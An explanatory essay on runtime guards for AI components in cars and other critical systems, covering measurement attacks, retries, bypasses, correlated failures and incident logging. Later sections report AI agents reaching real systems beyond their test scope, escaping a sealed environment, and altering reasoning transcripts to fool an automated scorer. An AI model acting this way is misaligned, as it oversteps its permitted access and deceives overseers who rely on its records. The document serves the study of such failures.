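A car can pass the van safely despite the theorem. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by fencing off the road. The guard can limit its approval to actions that are safe in both situations, such as passing slowly enough to stop if someone steps out. It can also hand control to the fallback. Operators may instead accept a small risk.

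A guard can track all the states that its sensor readings don't rule out, and approve only actions that are safe in every one of them. In the earlier example, the guard of a car travelling at 20 m/s had to act when the obstacle was 45.3 m away. If the sensor measures 50 m with an error of up to 8 m, the obstacle may be only 42 m away, so the car has to brake. If the error is at most 4 m, the obstacle is at least 46 m away and the car can continue for now. Better sensing reduces unnecessary braking, but safety depends on the stated error range being correct.

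Such ranges are easy to get wrong. If a guard tracks 13 quantities with a separate 95% range for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 will contain the true values only 51% of the time. The problem is worse for learned perception, because engineers don't know how large the errors may be in conditions they haven't tested.

### When an attacker controls some measurements

An attacker can choose measurement errors that no test of ordinary sensor noise would reveal. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller manages the load on each cell and a guard tries to prevent overload. Many of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker can easily obtain. Authentication can confirm which phone sent a report but not that the report is true.

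If an attacker may control $q$ measurement channels, the channels left after removing any $2q$ of them must still determine the state of the network. This condition is called $2q$-sparse observability. The number doubles for the same reason that a room needs three thermometers if one may be false. If there are only two and they disagree, nobody can tell which is right, but with three, the two correct ones agree. Three is also the smallest number that leaves one thermometer after any two are removed.

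Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a guard that intervenes only after the network has left its normal range. The proof of necessity assumes that the controller can push the network into the states that the guard can't distinguish. With noise, the condition is still necessary, but meeting it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The guard may need less information than this, because it only has to establish whether the network is safe. In a model with six cells, a guard that monitored every cell could tolerate one falsified channel. A guard for one particular cell could tolerate two, and a guard for the total load could tolerate three. But a guard for three of the cells did no better than one for all six, so the benefit depends on the safety requirement.

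Trusted measurements can help even more. If counters inside the base stations are enough to determine the state, the attacker can falsify every phone report without misleading the guard. In the model, three trusted counters raised the number of falsified channels the guard could tolerate from two to six. The counters' positions also mattered. The guard could tolerate two falsified channels with two counters in neighbouring cells, but only one with two counters far apart.

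If the measurements don't meet the condition, the guard has to give up either safety or availability. It can preserve safety by handing over to the fallback whenever any state consistent with its measurements is too close to danger. But an attacker who can push the network towards danger can force a handover at will.

These results come from a linear model of a phone network, so they don't transfer directly to camera images. But they suggest that even a geofenced drone is harder to guard than it seems. If its position comes only from satellite signals, and an attacker can falsify them, the guard has no other measurement to check them against.

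### Hazards of general-purpose models

Engineers who design a guard for a car at least know that the car must not hit anyone. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may not have such a clear hazard. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work examines a system in its context of use, such as a car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream work examines a model's general capabilities, such as evading human control or explaining how to make bombs.

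Upstream work is useful because some outputs are dangerous in almost any application. But as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, engineers can't anticipate a model's specific hazards without knowing where people will use it. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on AI guardrails, questions whether the usual idea of guardrails is too simple. It draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI.

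One traditional way to find hazards is to ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking what would happen if it were a lie, biased or offensive. These are sensible questions, but no conventional sensor can detect a lie. A guard against racial bias may even need a learned component to infer people's race if the data don't record it, which gives it the same problem as a guard that uses AI to find pedestrians.

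Giving the model a specific job makes the hazards easier to define. A medical assistant doesn't need to explain chemical weapons, so designers can block such requests and concentrate on medical errors. Bloomfield and Rushby cite OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper, which sometimes adds phrases that nobody said. In a patient's notes, this could produce a false list of prescribed drugs. A guard could compare the list with the pharmacy's records, but it would need a rule for genuine changes to a prescription.

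### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence for a particular system would be assurance that its perception is reliable within a stated operating domain. The lidar guarantee already provides this for obstacles that are tall enough. A fuller guarantee for a car would specify which kinds of road user the car can detect, at what distances and in what weather, and show that it can detect when those conditions no longer hold. If learning assurance could provide such a guarantee for a neural network, a guard could rely on AI perception, and the first two views would largely agree.

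Without such a guarantee, engineers could measure the guard's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it acts in time. The guard's own log leaves out hazards the guard never detected, so reviewers would need an independent record, perhaps from extra sensors on the car or at the roadside. Engineers could then apply the rule of three to every dangerous situation in that record, including those in which the guard did not intervene.

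Engineers would also have to count false alarms, because a guard that never let the car move would have perfect coverage. Since dangerous situations are rare, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also tracking less serious breaches, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. A rise in these could reveal a dirty sensor on one car, or a fault in the whole fleet's perception, before anyone is hurt.

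## Does the guard's guarantee survive retries, bypasses and shared faults?

Even if a guard's sensors are good enough, its supporters still have to fulfil their promise that developers can retrain or replace the AI without a new safety argument. Wan and colleagues call this promise "separation". It is valuable because developers release new AI models far more often than an authority could recertify a whole vehicle.

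The guarantee is easiest to maintain in the original Simplex design, where the guard receives one proposal per cycle and has exact information about the system's state. Many newer AI planners generate a large number of proposals and keep submitting them until the guard accepts one.

### How retrying weakens a statistical guard

Suppose a guard judges each proposed action with a statistical test and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. A robot has ten directions in which it could move, and all of them are blocked. A separate noisy sensor covers each direction, with a 5% chance of reporting that the way is clear. If the AI proposes the ten directions in turn, the probability that the guard admits at least one is

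$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 50 directions, the chance of at least one error is 0.92. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive the guard. Each test is as accurate as its designers promised, but the promised 5% error rate applies to a single proposal, and the robot acts on the first of many to pass.

These figures assume that the tests err independently. If all the tests relied on the same reading and always erred together, the probability would stay at 5%. If no two tests ever erred on the same occasion, the probabilities would add up to 100% after 20 proposals. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to plan for this worst case.

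One remedy is to cap the number of tries and make the test stricter. With at most 50 tries and an error rate of 0.1% per try, the chance of any error is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But a stricter test rejects more safe actions, and a planner that samples thousands of paths would need a far stricter test.

A correct proof checker avoids this problem, but if it has a fault, each new attempt is another chance to find it.

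### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the guard calculate a set of permitted actions from its own measurements before it considers any proposal. If the AI's proposal is in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Let $x$ be the true state of the system and $V(x)$ the actions that are safe there, meaning that they keep the system in its recoverable set. The guard has to limit the probability that its permitted set $\widehat{A}$ contains even one action outside $V(x)$:

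$$P\big(\widehat{A} \not\subseteq V(x)\big) \le \bar{\alpha}$$

This property is called setwise soundness. It limits the risk for every AI, because an unsafe proposal can get through only if the permitted set contains an unsafe action. The limit is exact, because an AI that knew the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one. No weaker condition on the guard would therefore protect against every AI.

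A car shows why retries no longer matter. Suppose the guard estimates that an obstacle is 42 to 58 m away, with at most a 5% chance that the true distance is outside this range. With the earlier braking figures and a check every 0.1 s, the car can stop within 42 m from any speed up to about 19 m/s, so the guard permits every speed up to that limit. Even if the AI requests 50 different speeds, the guard checks them all against the same range, so the probability that it permits an unsafe one stays at or below 5%.

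### The bound, and what it assumes

Over a whole journey of $T$ checks, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

- $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state falls outside the guard's estimated range at any time during the journey.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that, at check $t$, the guard's calculation permits an action that is not safe for every state in the range.
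- $\eta$ is the risk left over from the design, for example because the proof about the fallback relied on a model that turns out to be wrong.

The bound does not depend on the AI, so it stays the same even if developers replace the AI with a hostile one during the journey. A poor AI makes the fallback take over more often, which reduces performance. In the original Simplex design, where the guard has exact state information and switches by a fixed rule, $\eta$ is the only term left in the bound.

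Suppose $\Gamma$ is 0.0001, $\eta$ is 0.00001, and the guard makes ten checks a second for an hour, or 36,000 checks. If the guard estimates safety by random simulation, with an error probability of one in a million per check, those errors add 0.036 to the bound. The bound is then about 3.6%, nearly all of it from errors in the admission check.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation, such as comparing a speed with a limit, that permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the range. Engineers can prove once, when they build the guard, that the calculation always meets this condition. Every $\varepsilon_t$ is then zero, and the bound falls to $\Gamma + \eta$, or 0.011%. The remaining statistical risk comes from state estimation, because the estimate of the obstacle's position may still be wrong.

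The bound depends on several assumptions:

- *No bypass*: the AI can reach the actuators only through the guard.
- *A valid design proof*: except with probability $\eta$, the system stays safe as long as the guard's sets have been sound and it either carries out a safe action or switches to the fallback.
- *Error limits that hold for any AI*: $\Gamma$ and $\varepsilon_t$ must not depend on which AI is in control.
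- *Regularity*: the sets must be mathematically well behaved, which is automatic if the AI chooses from a finite list of actions.
- *A single guard*: if separate guards controlled the steering and the brakes, engineers would have to redo the analysis.

Engineers can easily overlook the requirement that the error limits hold for any AI. Suppose they measure the errors in the guard's distance estimates on journeys driven by a cautious AI. A bolder replacement might follow other cars more closely or drive more at night, conditions in which the errors are larger. The old value of $\Gamma$ would then no longer apply, even though the guard hadn't changed. It would also no longer apply if the guard used learned perception and developers retrained it. The guarantee covers changes to the part of the AI that proposes actions, but it covers changes to perception only if the guard's estimates don't depend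 on it.

$\Gamma$ also has to cover the whole journey. A 99.99% probability that the range contains the true state at each check is not enough, because over 36,000 checks the permitted error probabilities add up to more than 100%.

These results are mathematical, so they don't show that anyone can achieve a small $\Gamma$ on a city street. The same paper's theorem about ambiguous readings explains why this may be impossible without stopping the car very often.

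### A way around the guard

If the AI can bypass the guard on a fraction $p$ of occasions, it will carry out unsafe actions at least $p$ times as often as it would with no guard. In a car, the bypass might be a diagnostic port, a remote-update link or a second computer that can also command the brakes.

A bypass can also be hidden in the guard's own rules. Wan and colleagues give the example of a guard that skips its check when the AI reports high confidence. An AI that always reports high confidence would never be checked. The guard can safely use information from the AI to remove actions from the permitted set, but not to add any.

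Engineers can believe a system is isolated when it is not, as events in 2026 showed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that had built the environments knew about the connection.

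The connection was hard to notice because most test runs did no harm. In its first search, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and found that six had reached real organisations' systems. That search overlooked some runs, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. A long series of uneventful runs is therefore poor evidence of isolation, because an open path does no visible harm until the AI uses it.

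The tests had also relied on a single layer of protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this layer was largely the configuration of the environment itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and, before a series of tests begins, to have the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision. During the tests, partners should monitor network activity and end any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

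Engineers can test a guard in a vehicle in the same way, by sending commands from the AI's computer along every physical and network connection and confirming that none reaches the actuators except through the guard. They should repeat the test after any change to the wiring or configuration, because even a proven hypervisor separates only what it is configured to separate. Checking the settings is not enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

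Information from the AI can mislead a guard that relies on it. Anthropic tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed one incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Programs that fail together

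If engineers cannot make the guard reliable enough on its own, they may also count the AI's reliability when they estimate the risk. Harm occurs only if the AI proposes something dangerous and the guard misses it. As with two perception systems, engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. If both can fail for the same reason, known as a common-cause failure, the true risk is higher than that product.

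The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority answer. This would make software much more reliable if the versions failed independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that analysed radar data and decided whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

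Six versions never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. The shared failures occurred in versions by students at both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them.

Some of the mistakes were natural. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

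Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of multiple versions by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. The programs were small, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others shared.

### Why 10⁻⁴ twice need not give 10⁻⁸

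Engineers can calculate how much it matters that some inputs are hard for every version. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. If two teams work entirely separately, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is the average of $\theta(x)^2$, which equals

$$(\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with a 1% chance of failure on each, and the rest never cause a failure. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000 on average, or $10^{-4}$. Both fail on

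$$0.01 \times 0.01^2 = 10^{-6}$$

of inputs, which is 100 times the $10^{-8}$ that simple multiplication gives. Nobody copied anyone's work in this example, and the difficulty of the inputs is the only thing the two versions share.

The same result follows from a more general formula. For two channels with failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their failures, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability of a joint failure as

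$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each channel fails with probability $10^{-4}$, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises the probability that both fail to about $10^{-6}$. If the correlation is 1, the second channel adds no protection.

Engineers can't easily measure such a small correlation. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 million occasions without a joint failure to support a rate of $10^{-8}$, and with that much evidence they could judge the whole system directly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing can provide modest confidence in independence or show that it is absent, but they know of no feasible way to validate independence to the level the multiplication requires.

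### Correlated errors in AI models

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers have begun to repeat the old experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents from several companies write programs to the 1986 specification in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

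Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting thus protects well against one unusually bad version, but much less well against a mistake that most versions share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved under 30% of the possible improvement. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, which is discouraging for safety because a guard is most likely to be needed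 in unusual situations.

Errors also coincide when AI models judge the same material:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.
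- *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. But on 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right.

Choosing a guard from a different company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than their origin.

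Engineers also can't assume that better models will fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The relationship seems to depend on the task, so engineers have to measure the correlation for the pair they intend to use. These studies are good evidence against assuming independence, but their error rates are far higher than a critical system could tolerate, so they don't show how often a car's AI and its guard would fail together.

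### A second channel that may be perfect

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, considers a complex channel A and a channel B that is simple enough to be free of faults. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, such as an obstacle in the road. Let $p_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could ever make it fail. If harm occurs only when both channels fail, then

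$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect and A fails on that demand. Engineers determined whether B contains a fault when they built it. If $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand, so $p_A$ can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The result holds even in the worst case, where an imperfect B fails every time A does.

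Suppose tests show that a driving AI fails to avoid an obstacle on at most one demand in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Engineers have also proved the guard and fallback correct, and after considering what could be wrong with the proof they are 99% confident that neither has a fault. Then

$$10^{-4} \times 0.01 = 10^{-6}$$

Demonstrating this rate by testing the complete system would take about three million demands. Reaching $10^{-8}$ would require 99.99% confidence that the guard is perfect, which few could justify.

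The result strongly favours simple guards. A guard that relies on a neural network to find pedestrians will almost certainly miss one eventually, so its probability of imperfection is close to 1, and the product is barely lower than the AI's failure rate. Such a guard may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to show this by measuring how often the guard and the AI fail together. The formula also covers only missed hazards, so engineers have to limit the risk from false alarms separately.

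In practice, nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and one doubt may affect both. For example, the tests of the AI and the proof of the guard may both assume that obstacles never fall from bridges. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability $C$ that something undermines both claims. In the worst case, both channels then fail, and the risk becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,p_Ap_B$$

If $C$ is one in 1,000, the total is about $10^{-3}$, or 1,000 times the figure in the example. A better guard would barely reduce it, so the engineers would do more good by looking for mistakes in the requirements.

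### Splitting a requirement between channels

Aviation and car standards let engineers use less demanding methods for one channel if another channel can prevent the harm. They assign a level of rigour to each channel and don't multiply the channels' failure probabilities.

The aircraft-systems standard ARP4754A allows engineers to divide a function at level A, aviation's strictest, between two independent channels. Either one channel is at level A and the other at level C, or both are at level B. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a typical design puts a simple monitor at level A and the complex function at level C. The planned standard for machine learning extends to level C, so an AI component could in principle be the less critical half of a level A function.

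Fenn and colleagues list the conditions for doing this with a guard:

- The AI component must itself reach at least level C.
- The guard must correctly detect every failure of the AI that matters, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the AI may cause the guard to fail.

They think partitioning and similar measures can meet the last condition, but doubt whether anyone can meet the other two. Engineers can also take the reduction only once. If they have already lowered a system's level because another system backs it up, they cannot lower it again for an AI component inside that system.

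Shared software can break the separation between the AI and its guard. For example, the guard might receive camera images after the AI's software has cleaned and resized them. Fenn and colleagues point out that this processing would then need the same assurance level as the guard, because a fault in it could corrupt the images that both rely on.

The car standard ISO 26262 uses the letters in the opposite order, with D the strictest and A the least strict. Ordinary quality management, or QM, sits below A. Engineers can split a level D requirement between two channels as D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Each channel must be able to meet the safety requirement on its own, and engineers must show that neither a shared cause nor a fault spreading from one channel to the other would defeat both. The split applies to mistakes in development and does not relax the limits on random hardware failures.

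ARP4754A considers independence both in what the channels do and in how engineers develop them. Separate teams and tools reduce the chance of a shared coding mistake. But the students in the 1986 experiment also worked separately, so giving the channels different tasks as well is safer. If an AI recognises pedestrians in camera images while the guard uses lidar only to check whether anything is in the way, a mistake about what pedestrians look like affects only the AI. The two channels may still share a power supply, a clock or a dirty windscreen, and engineers have to look for such causes of shared failure one by one.

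These rules also limit how freely developers can replace the AI. With a D and QM split, the guard must meet the whole safety requirement, so a new AI needs little new safety evidence as long as the channels remain independent and the guard's assumptions still hold. Aviation's A and C split requires level C evidence for the AI, which developers must produce again for each new version. Engineers who use the possibly-perfect argument must also remeasure $p_A$, because the old figure applies to the previous AI.

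## Must an explanation come from inside the AI component?

When a guard overrides the AI, engineers can state exactly which limit the AI was about to break. They usually can't say why, and they disagree about whether an explanation has to include the reason.

Some people think a critical decision remains unexplained until somebody knows the model's own reasoning. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that developers can't fully set the limits on an opaque model's behaviour, and that this keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses. Others think most purposes need only a good record of the inputs, the results each component passed to the next, the rules the software applied, and the guard's interventions. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK's nuclear regulator, is closer to this view. It recommends examining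 the whole system before concentrating hazard analysis on the AI component.

### Who needs the explanation

EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. An operator, an accident investigator and an assessor need very different explanations.

An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to intervene. The message "Obstacle ahead, braking" gives a safety driver enough information to decide, while an account of the network's internal activity would arrive too late to help. EASA's Issue 02 calls for systems that indicate the AI's confidence in its output and monitor whether conditions are still inside the operating domain. A confidence figure can mislead too, since a network may misclassify a pedestrian as a lamp post with 98% confidence.

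An investigator has months to work and needs to know the sequence of events. EASA wants enough recorded data to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and to identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. Airlines also use the same data to monitor their operations, and manufacturers use it to look for drift. EASA treats these routine uses separately, and they don't require a crash-protected recorder.

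An assessor has to judge the system before any accident, including how it would behave in situations that nobody has recorded. EASA expects explanations at this stage to clarify the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. A log of past decisions does little to support that last claim. Adelard says that opaque decision-making and vague specifications make hazard analysis very difficult, and that testing can only partly make up for them. The case for looking inside the model is therefore strongest at this stage. EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent enough, but it offers methods for looking inside only as illustrations, because the research is still developing.

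### What European law requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires the systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Neither article requires an account of the model's internal reasoning.

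These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them mainly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. After the deadline, a manufacturer can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before it, unless the system's design changes significantly.

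Some separate transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026. They require companies to disclose, for example, that a person is talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake.

The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to the rules of their own industries, and the amendment treats machinery the same way. In aviation, the specifications in EASA's NPA 2025-07 are still proposals. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records would show whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, but not what the car's perception system had detected.

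### One braking event, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from beside a parked van. With the earlier braking figures and a check every 0.1 s, the guard has to act once an obstacle is closer than

$$12 \times 0.5 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} + 12 \times 0.1 = 19.2 \text{ m}$$

A good record of the event might look like this:

| Time (s) | Part | Entry |
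|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Sensors | Camera image and lidar readings stored |
| 0.04 | Perception, version 7.3 | Parked van on the right; lane clear |
| 0.06 | Planner, version 4.1 | Continue at 12 m/s |
| 0.07 | Guard, version 2.0 | Lidar obstacle in lane at 20.1 m; limit 19.2 m; command accepted |
| 0.10 | Sensors | Camera image and lidar readings stored |
| 0.14 | Perception, version 7.3 | Parked van on the right; lane clear |
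| 0.16 | Planner, version 4.1 | Continue at 12 m/s |
| 0.17 | Guard, version 2.0 | Lidar obstacle in lane at 18.9 m; limit 19.2 m; command rejected; full braking |
| 2.60 | Wheel sensors | Car stationary |

The car stops 0.9 m short of the pedestrian. Engineers can see from the record that the perception software failed to detect her, that the planner continued because its object list showed a clear lane, and that the guard braked because its own lidar check found an obstacle inside the limit. The guard records the rule's inputs and result, so anyone can repeat the comparison. If it had recorded only "override", nobody could tell a correct stop from a false alarm.

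The object list is a named intermediate representation, a result inside the system that people can read. With an end-to-end network, the record would contain only the camera image and the car's path. Developers can train such a network to display an object list as well, but the list explains the path only if the planning part receives the list and nothing else. Even then, the numbers in the list may carry hidden information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that networks can encode more in their scores for named concepts than the names suggest.

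Investigators can use the version numbers to retrieve the exact software. EASA also wants developers to archive the datasets and tools used to build each model, and to trace every dataset to its source. Investigators could then check how many of version 7.3's training images showed a person next to a van.

All the entries need a common clock. The car travels 1.2 m in 0.1 s, so if the lidar's clock were wrong by 0.1 s, an investigator might match the second guard decision with the first distance, 20.1 m. The guard's correct stop would then look like a false alarm.

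### Protecting the record, and replaying it

A log is poor evidence if the system it describes can edit it. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) describes how two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched ways to alter or delete these transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. No one could question the main model afterwards because it was no longer available.

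A separate recorder that accepts entries from the AI but gives it no means of changing them avoids part of this problem. Engineers can also make tampering visible with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the recorder stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so a change to any entry makes all the later fingerprints wrong. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the recorder should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a computer the attacker doesn't control. This reveals changes made to an entry after the recorder stored it, but not false reports from a component.

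A complete log is also useless if nobody can find the relevant part. After its first review of the security-test incidents missed one, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

With the inputs and old versions preserved, engineers can replay the braking event. They can also add the pedestrian to the object list and run only the planner. If the planner now brakes, the fault is in perception. If it still doesn't brake, both perception and the planner need repair. This test runs the real software, so it provides better evidence than someone's reading of the log.

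In the Uber investigation, the logged classifications showed that the system had lost the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber could correct that fault without knowing how a neural network worked internally.

But the log did not show why the classification kept changing. Similarly, the braking record shows that perception missed the pedestrian, but not why. Her pale coat may have blended into the white van, or the network's training data may have included few people so close to parked vehicles. The guard prevented this collision either way, but engineers need to know the cause to prevent the next miss. They need to know it much more urgently where no adequate guard exists.

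### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the gap by using models whose workings people can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation of an opaque model is usually a simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when to distrust it.

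Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can use more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules based only on age, sex and number of previous offences, which predicts rearrest about as accurately. A defendant can check three rules, but a typing error among 130 factors may go unnoticed.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a model can be accurate without being opaque, at least where each input already has a meaning. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so a readable one is probably among them. This supports applying her advice to a guard, whose stopping rule is already a readable model, and to components with a few physical inputs.

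Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin and her co-workers have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, so a user can see which beak or wing the network matched. But *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgement. Changes that people barely notice, such as those from image compression, could make the network rate two matching parts as dissimilar. A readable layout therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand how the network works.

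### Do explanations reflect the real cause?

Feature attribution is a common way to explain an opaque classifier. It scores each input by how much it contributed to the output, often shown as a heat map over an image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, a widely used class of these methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the model would respond to small changes in its input.

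Suppose, for example, that a network's pedestrian score depends on the brightness of one patch of the image. The score is 0 when the patch is black, rises to 1 at 80% brightness, and falls to 0.5 at full brightness. Methods of this class credit a fully bright patch with the total change from black, which is +0.5. A user would expect from this that dimming the patch slightly would lower the score, but it would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can show the effect of such changes better than many complicated attribution methods.

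In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on false clues, such as a small tag or a blurred background, in medical images and photographs of dogs. Post hoc explanations were ineffective at revealing these clues when the user did not already know which one to look for, and background blur was particularly hard to find. The explanations could also wrongly suggest that a normal network relied on a false clue. Heat maps may therefore have failed to expose the bear classifier's reliance on snow before anyone suspected it.

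In an earlier and even simpler test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some kinds of heat map changed, as they should. Others, such as those produced by guided backpropagation, still highlighted much the same outlines, so they had been responding largely to edges in the picture.

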